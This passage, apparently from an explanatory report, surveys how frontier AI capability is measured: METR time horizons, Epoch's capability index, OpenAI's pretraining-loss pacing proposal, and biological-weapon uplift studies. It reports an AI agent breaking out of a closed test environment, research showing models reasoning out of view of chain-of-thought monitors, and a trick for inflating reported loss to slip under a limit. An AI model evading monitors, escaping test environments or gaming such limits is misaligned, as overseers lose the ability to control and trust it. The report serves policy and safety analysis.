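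The data are weakest for long tasks. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The measured times are also biased, because METR counts only successful attempts, and in the largest group of tasks only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. People who would have needed the longest were probably more likely to give up, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

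These uncertainties matter most for forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach 167 hours in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, in June 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2028 if it doubles every 196 days. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low.

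### When models outgrew the tasks

METR can locate the 50 percent point only if the model fails a good share of the long tasks. If the model succeeds on nearly all of them, that point lies beyond the data, and very different curves fit almost equally well. This is why the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

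Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. To time three people on a 40-hour task, METR must pay for 120 hours of skilled work, or more if some of them fail. Meanwhile, the next models arrive within months. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged the model roughly on trend, partly because of evidence Anthropic shared.

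By September 2026, outside testing had become a supplement to information from the developer. METR based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. For Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, METR gave its conclusion in words, calling the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

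On November 20, METR published a new version of its time-horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

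The open-ended tasks are harder to score. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. They rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Open-ended tasks are closer to the work that matters for AI research, but two groups of researchers could easily place the bar differently. Automatic scoring avoids that problem for 8-hour programming tasks, and the best models now pass most of them.

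### How people read the chart

METR's time-horizon graph has drawn more attention than any other measure of AI capability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly sharing screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers. It quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". A general news story from February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, described the whole technology world as focused on the latest update. The graph has a smaller role in law, since lawmakers have relied on training compute instead.

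The same news story described AI as getting "twice as good" about every seven months. A doubled horizon means only that a model completes tasks twice as long at the same success rate. METR corrects several other misreadings on its website. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long a model can work on its own, and models usually finish several times faster than people do. Solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row also wouldn't amount to a 1,000-hour horizon, because those problems are easy to divide among many workers.

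The chart also doesn't cover all work. METR found that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The people METR times also start each task without prior context, like a new employee or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A model with an 8-hour horizon may therefore only be able to do work that takes an experienced employee 30 to 90 minutes.

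Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts from the chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For matching models and an 80 percent success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the forecasts by converting ECI scores into time horizons, so this is not a comparison with METR's own measurements. If the companies' figures reflect how fast their own employees work, the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers could explain much of the gap, but the forecasts would still be about two to seven times as long as OpenAI's figure. Part of the gap is probably real, because real assignments are vaguer than test tasks and OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on them.

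### How Epoch AI combines many benchmarks

Epoch AI's approach avoids the need to time anyone. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) places models on one scale with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If two students take different papers, their raw marks aren't comparable. But if enough other students took both papers, an examiner can work out which one was harder and adjust for it. In the ECI, models are the students and whole benchmarks are the questions:

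score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as *C* passes *D*. Epoch AI's software searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that together best reproduce all the published scores.

Suppose that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a hard one has a difficulty of 165, and both have a slope of 0.1. The formula then predicts these scores:

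| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 18% |
| 170 | 95% | 62% |
| 190 | 99% | 92% |

As capability rises from 170 to 190, scores on the easy benchmark rise only four points because it is saturated, while scores on the hard one rise 30. A new model tested only on the hard benchmark would get a capability of 165 if it scored 50 percent, and could be compared with an old model tested only on the easy one. The scale can therefore outlast any single benchmark, as long as Epoch AI keeps finding harder ones and enough models are tested on both old and new benchmarks.

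The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 165 is not 10 percent more capable than one at 150.

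The ECI is a composite indicator whose benchmark weights come from a statistical fit rather than a committee. The choice of benchmarks still matters. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first topped the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On mathematics alone, Astra scored a record 170. On software engineering alone, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so an index with more programming tests could have reversed their order.

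Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which can move the score of a model that hasn't changed. In 2026 it switched to a statistical method that gives better estimates of uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Anthropic also calculates an internal version of the index.

### The speed-up of 2024 and the current record

Epoch AI examined the best ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. It compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a bend. The bent line fit better, and it fit best with the bend at April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before the bend and by 15.5 points a year after it.

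The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but the size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. Only 17 models set a record in those four years. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data, the 90 percent interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. Epoch AI did not test a curve that steepens gradually, which might fit just as well and would have no turning point. METR's data gave a similar result, a 40 percent speed-up in October 2024.

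The most likely cause is reinforcement learning, which companies began using much more heavily around that time to train models to reason at length. This training works best where software can check the answer. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on a fourth, which tests models under conditions that recent training had not focused on. Epoch AI had little data for the fourth measure, but warned that the acceleration may not be general.

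In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released soon afterward, roughly matched the record.

The ECI's yearly rate of increase depends on the period measured, so any quoted rate should state the period. The trend line from April 2024 to December 2025 rises 15.5 points a year, while in September 2026 Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at about 14. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the record of 174 implies a rise of about 19 points a year since then. That last figure probably overstates the underlying pace, because it depends on only two models, one of which had just set a record above the trend.

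### Capability has no natural unit

A more basic objection is that these scales have no fixed unit. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming whether water goes from 10 to 11 degrees or from 50 to 51. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has this property. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because one more percentage point could mean a trivial gain or a huge one. Without a fixed unit, nobody can say whether capability is growing exponentially, steadily or ever more slowly.

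Data that Epoch AI published for both scales show how much this matters. The time horizons come from METR's original tasks.

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 18.7 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 289 minutes |

About 15 months separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 14 separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. The gain in time horizon was nine times as large in the later period as in the earlier one when measured in minutes, but only 1.6 times as large when the same measurements are expressed in doublings. The gain in ECI points was almost five times as large. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same ECI score, but one has twice the other's time horizon. The error bars on both scales are wide enough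 to account for that discrepancy.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

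The best models passed through that flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid doubling in those years may have come from the tasks. The flat stretch can't explain why horizons kept doubling quickly in 2025, when the best models' horizons were well past 30 minutes and the relationship was again close to METR's assumption.

The best reply to Lewis is that human working time is useful even if it isn't a unit of capability, because employers pay for it. When a horizon grows from 8 hours to 16, the longest jobs that a model completes with a 50% success rate would cost about twice as much to hire out, and people can check that claim. This reply works only for the kind of task that METR tests, because an hour of programming and an hour of clicking through a website are very different amounts of work for a model. It also doesn't support the broader claim that most readers take from the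 chart, that AI in general is improving exponentially.

Scientists have a formula that converts CO2 concentration into radiative forcing. Nobody has found a similar formula for converting time horizons or ECI points into economic output, let alone into harm.

Some decisions require only a ranking of models. For example, a company could promise stronger safeguards for any model that scores above a reference model, no matter how far above. But to know how long it has to prepare those safeguards, the company must predict when a model will reach that level, which requires a scale on which past progress is a guide to future progress.

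### What a rise says about risk

Kwa and colleagues connect longer horizons to severe harm because some of the worst outcomes, such as an AI system developing weapons or copying itself beyond human control, involve long sequences of difficult steps. A model that can work reliably for only ten minutes can't do these things alone. Time horizon is more directly linked to harm than training compute, which is only one input to capability. But nobody knows the horizon at which such harm becomes possible, and a person who guides a model through each step can do damage even if the model's horizon is much shorter.

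When the best time horizon was 50 minutes and the hardest test tasks took a day or more, METR could largely rule out a model carrying out a project of several weeks by itself. With a result such as "more than 16 hours", it can rule out much less. The time horizon therefore became less informative about danger just as models became capable enough for that information to matter.

The ECI still separates the best models, but its link to harm is weaker. Epoch AI is confident that the index tracks a single underlying factor but admits that the factor is hard to interpret. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model with a record score can therefore still fail at ordinary office work, and the score is even less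 informative about a specific danger such as help with biological weapons.

Companies can raise both scores without cheating. METR keeps most of its tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but a company that trains its models heavily on programming problems will still improve on METR's tasks, because they are mostly programming problems. ECI benchmarks with public questions are even easier to prepare for. If companies keep concentrating on work that software can check, both scores will rise faster than ability at other work. A law with a capability threshold would instead give companies a reason to score low, and outside testers would then have to make sure that the scores reflected the model's full ability.

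Neither scale includes safeguards or defenses. METR treats them separately, and its *Progress Report* (2025) lists research on capabilities, on monitoring AI behavior and on overall risk as three lines of work. The frontier score also leaves out who can use a model. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that the browser's developers had written but users had not yet received. Delivering those fixes faster would have reduced the danger without changing any model's score.

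## Pretraining loss: the measure OpenAI proposed for shared limits

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers can measure it as soon as a model completes the first stage of training, whereas METR and Epoch AI test finished models. Companies use it to guide their research and rarely publish it. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures since GPT-3.5. He proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better.

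The proposal is part of a debate about pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances so that safeguards can keep up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to slow down together, but nobody had settled how to measure the speed, as KIberblick noted in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki wrote that month that no lab could monitor its models and keep them to their intended aims well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

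### From probabilities to a score

A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

*N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p₁* is the probability that the model gave to the first of them. Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average to a loss of 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, so the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 2.15 equally likely options. Perfect prediction would mean a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no model can achieve this because real text contains choices that nobody could foresee.

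OpenAI published losses, although people in the debate usually call them "perplexity". The table converts them to perplexities assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice in training software. If OpenAI used base 2 instead, a loss of 0.99 would correspond to a perplexity of 1.99. The last column, 1 divided by the perplexity, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

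| Level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Breakthroughs in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, because software that predicts a text well needs to store only what it failed to predict. At a loss of 0.99, a million tokens of test text would compress to about 179 kilobytes. At 0.76, they would compress to about 137 kilobytes, or 23 percent less.

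### Pachocki's case for loss

OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models from GPT-3.5 on, the test text is internal OpenAI code that the company kept out of training. A model could score well on text it had memorized in training, and private code is less likely than web pages to accidentally end up in the training data. Code is also more predictable than prose, so these values aren't comparable with perplexities for ordinary English.

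Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques, though they seem to produce separate skills, harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, and that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly from progress in compression. If so, loss could serve as a general measure of capability, no matter how much of the research AI does itself. He admits that competitors could tell from the figures where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs that.

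GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, was the first model to converse fluently. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss fell unevenly between those levels. Mowshowitz noticed that it had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was far lower for GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model had a lower loss still.

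Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Loss fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the mathematical breakthroughs, and would have to fall only another 0.06 from there to reach the top of that range. He also thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He does not know what the new capabilities will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers could therefore use the curve to see that something new may be close, but not to work out which danger to prepare for.

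### The link to monitoring

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies use a second AI system to check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. The check works less well if the model can do the hard part of a task without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki helped supervise, examined this ability and how well models can control what their written reasoning shows. A lower pretraining loss improved unwritten reasoning, as did some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers called both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

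Other researchers see the same trend. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, Draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models with a lower loss do more without visible reasoning, and asked all frontier labs to publish how the two are related in their own models. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening in its tests.

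Loss is therefore tied more specifically to one kind of risk than training compute or the ECI is. If a model's loss falls, its developer has reason to trust the usual monitor less, whatever the model scores on other tests. But nobody has yet established the loss at which monitoring fails, and a change in a network's design could improve unwritten reasoning without changing the loss.

Pachocki therefore wants developers to stop at a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to the systems that monitor chains of thought. Further limits would follow in the same way. In a December 7 interview with MIT Technology Review, he insisted that developers need to set a point at which they will stop.

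### OpenAI's statement of November 30

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while. On November 30, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned its central idea into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*: the limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

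In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not give its value, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) reads the statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

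OpenAI has at least shown that it can pause work on its strongest models. According to the statement, it stopped training and evaluating them in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment. But that pause followed an incident, whereas the proposed limits are meant to stop developers before one happens.

### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool because it helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He wrote that pacing must prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight, and he saw three weaknesses in using a limit on loss for that purpose.

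The most basic limitation of pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

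GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Despite these examples, loss has some value as a measure of capability. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, as one would expect from its lower loss if the two had similar later training. Loss gives some indication of the capability of the base model that RL builds on, but a limit on loss would not limit the capability that RL adds.

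Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they organize training or format the test. The third is that developers who could not improve pretraining under a cap would put more effort into RL, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's own monitoring study offers some support, since it linked RL to models' control over their written reasoning. But it also linked lower loss to reasoning that monitors cannot see, so it doesn't settle which path is more dangerous.

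Kaplan wants companies to combine measures of overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and others, and The Rupture Brief notes that he also raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the labs. If each measure had its own limit, two reassuring results could not offset an alarming one, but companies that have not yet agreed on a single limit would have to agree on three.

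### How much progress a cap would leave

Kaplan's comparisons show that capability can rise while loss stays the same, but they don't show how much of ordinary progress happens this way. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that share for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test.

1. Ivanov took every reasoning model that had an ECI score and an available base model, meaning the version before later training. DeepSeek V4 Pro was too big for the computer. The other 19 came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

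2. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous text. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so no model could have memorized it. An adjustment removed the effect of different ways of splitting text into tokens.

3. Ivanov then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and its release date:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × years

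The term *c*, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in ECI scores among the 19 models.

4. For comparison, Ivanov calculated how fast the best open-weight reasoning models had improved overall. That rate was 13.3 points a year, with a 90 percent interval from 11.6 to 14.9.

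At a fixed loss, these models improved about 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier (6.9 divided by 13.3), with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. The type of text Ivanov used hardly affected the result. Restricting the data to models from a single lab changed it more, but the result stayed within the error bars.

If the same held for frontier companies, a cap that froze the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Gains that now take one year would take about 1.9 years, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years across the interval. Ivanov considers this a useful slowdown, and perhaps the right amount. But models would keep getting stronger under this cap, even though a limit that developers promise not to cross sounds as if it would stop progress.

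Ivanov doubts the estimate carries over to closed models, especially once a cap leaves later training and inference compute as the only ways to improve. Companies would move staff and chips from pretraining into that work, and progress at a fixed loss could speed up. Anthropic's figures suggest it can be much faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points higher at nearly the same loss. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in under a year. But those gains came when companies were just beginning to train models to reason, and may be hard to repeat.

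A cap could also slow progress by more than Ivanov's estimate. The release date in the formula stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months, including whatever open-weight developers learned from stronger closed models. If developers trained on those models' answers, part of the 6.9 points came indirectly from better pretraining elsewhere, and a cap on every company would remove that source. Gains from RL may also run out if the base model never improves. Nobody has observed frontier development under a cap, so the 52 percent is best read as a warning that capping loss alone would leave much progress unaffected.

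### Tokens and test text

Two models that predict text equally well can have different losses if they split it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a passage comes to 1,000 tokens for one company's model and 1,300 for another's, and the negative logarithms add up to 800 for both. Dividing by the number of tokens gives losses of 0.80 and 0.62. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Without an adjustment for this, Anthropic would seem closer to the limit than it is.

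Several OpenAI employees replied that they had not yet made a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. The usual solution is to divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, which would make the 0.80 and 0.62 in this example equal. Davidmanheim accepted that the proposal left room for an adjustment, but objected that rivals should not have to explain why a common rule needs changing to be fair.

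Differences between test texts are harder to remove. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the curves are comparable, and even those must be compared carefully. If one company's code contains more routine passages, its models have less left to learn from it and their loss may fall more slowly.

An independent organization could collect new text from after each model's training cutoff, as Ivanov did, and keep it secret until the test. It would still need access to the base models and the exact probabilities they assign to the text, which the companies do not release. Evaluators who already work inside the companies could run such a test without removing the models or the text.

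The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve, nearly flat for years and then steep, might come partly from the way OpenAI measured it. One of his objections was that recent models train more on code, which would improve their loss on code without making them better in general. Ivanov found that code, web text and other text gave much the same results for open-weight models, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

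Mowshowitz doubted that the shape was an artifact but considered it possible, and noted that OpenAI admits its test text is small. He also mentioned a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. If the newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict and the loss per token goes up. That could have hidden some real progress during the flat stretch.

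The doubt matters for anyone who uses the curve to estimate when a model will reach 0.70. OpenAI could largely resolve it by publishing the loss per character on several kinds of text, with error bars.

### Loss as a public indicator

Loss measures how many bits of information a model failed to predict. A bit means the same in 2026 as in 2022, whereas time horizons and the ECI lack a fixed unit. If developers replace the test text, they can run old models on the new one to continue the series. Testers don't need to find the best prompt or decide how long the model may think, because written reasoning doesn't reduce the loss. Loss is also available before RL begins, which gives companies and regulators time to prepare for a stronger model.

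Some close observers want more companies to publish this measure. METR's Ajeya Cotra called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped others would follow OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought it misses at least half the picture but still called for every frontier company to publish its scores. He would at first accept figures that outsiders can't compare between companies, because the change from one model to the next within a company is the most informative part.

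OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so people who watched only that number would probably have concluded that OpenAI had almost stopped making progress. But the ECI rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 during that time, mostly because of training done after pretraining.

Loss is also hard for a lay reader to interpret. Its values cover a narrow range, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 looks trivial even though Pachocki expects it to bring transformative capabilities. Lower loss means better prediction but possibly more danger, so readers would have to treat a falling line on the chart as a reason for more concern.

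Publishing loss regularly for specialists, with a capability score beside it to show the effect of RL, would be valuable and take little extra work, because companies already measure loss. The main drawback for them is that competitors would learn how they are doing. Without outside checks, the public would have to trust each company to report its own score accurately.

### Loss as a limit

Under a limit, a company that wants to continue training has a reason to report a high loss, and a high loss is easy to produce. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity, and therefore its loss, is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

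A less obvious trick would be to alter a model with a loss of 0.70 to always put 10 percent of its probability on a meaningless symbol. Every real token would then get 90 percent of its former probability, which would raise the loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to about 0.81. Blocking the symbol when customers use the model would restore the original predictions exactly. An inspector with full access could spot this, but subtler versions would be harder to find.

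Zach Stein-Perlman replied to Davidmanheim that it was surely easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming its useful abilities. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but still considered the loss of a pretrained model harder to game than most alternatives. Both may be right. Pretraining is meant to reduce loss, so a company that trains normally can't easily avoid a low one. The limit would work reasonably well among companies that intend to comply, but badly against one that wants to cheat, unless inspectors can examine its models.

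Stein-Perlman also objected to any limit on individual models, because companies held at the limit could keep discovering better training methods. They could then use those methods all at once when the limit rose, or a thief who ignored the limit could steal them. He preferred caps on compute, followed by mandatory delays before deployment. A compute cap would slow research as well as the development of finished models. However, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which shows how much a company can now achieve below such a cap.

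Developers can set delays without measuring capability. On the day of OpenAI's statement, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. He also postponed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anyone with access to the company's records can check whether it waited as long as it said it would. But a fixed delay doesn't depend on how big the next step is or whether the safeguards are ready, which a limit on loss is meant to address.

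Pachocki's limit would stay in place until monitoring reached a concrete milestone, but OpenAI has not defined one, and the monitoring tool companies use now is getting weaker. If the companies that want to proceed also decide when monitoring is good enough, the limit will not restrain them, even if they report their loss honestly. A cap on loss would be useful alongside a limit on capability after RL, with outside evaluators checking both the scores and the milestone.

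## Dangerous-capability scores: closer to harm, harder to publish and compare

Dangerous-capability evaluations test directly whether a model could help someone break into a power company or make a biological weapon, so they have a clearer link to harm than training compute, pretraining loss or a general capability score. A falling loss may be a sign that a stronger model is coming, but it doesn't show whether that model will have these abilities. But the evaluations are expensive and partly secret, and they soon become too easy for new models.

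### Questions, simulations and uplift studies

The cheapest test is a set of questions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote questions on chemistry and biology and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience. AISI reports that these experts scored 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology, and that models have since far surpassed them in biology. Testers can give every new model the same questions, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model could guide someone through the work.

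In a simulated task, the model uses tools to pursue a goal. AISI builds "cyber ranges", which are imitation company networks for models to break into. A range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, but only against the defenses its designers included.

Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who don't. They come closest to measuring what matters for misuse, which is how much more damage a person could do with the model's help, but they take the longest and need many participants.

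*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers use such tests to reach a decision. They may conclude that a new model is safe because it scores lower than one already judged safe. They may test for a single skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts think holds attackers back. Or they may simulate a large part of an attack, which requires fewer assumptions about where attackers get stuck.

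Results are hard to compare because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, defining uplift relative to what a person could achieve with ordinary web searches and published literature. It cites an early RAND Corporation study that used this comparison. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

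The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares a new model, Beam, with a Chinese rival, Kimi K3. Ten people used each model, and each person had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would have shown only whether Beam adds to the danger from a model that people can already use. If every developer compares its new model with the latest rival, each increase can look small while the total danger keeps growing.

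### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public uplift study in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Three of the tasks were the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers used a stand-in virus of a type common in gene therapy.

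The study randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants got safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

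Four people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on this outcome. The results for single tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

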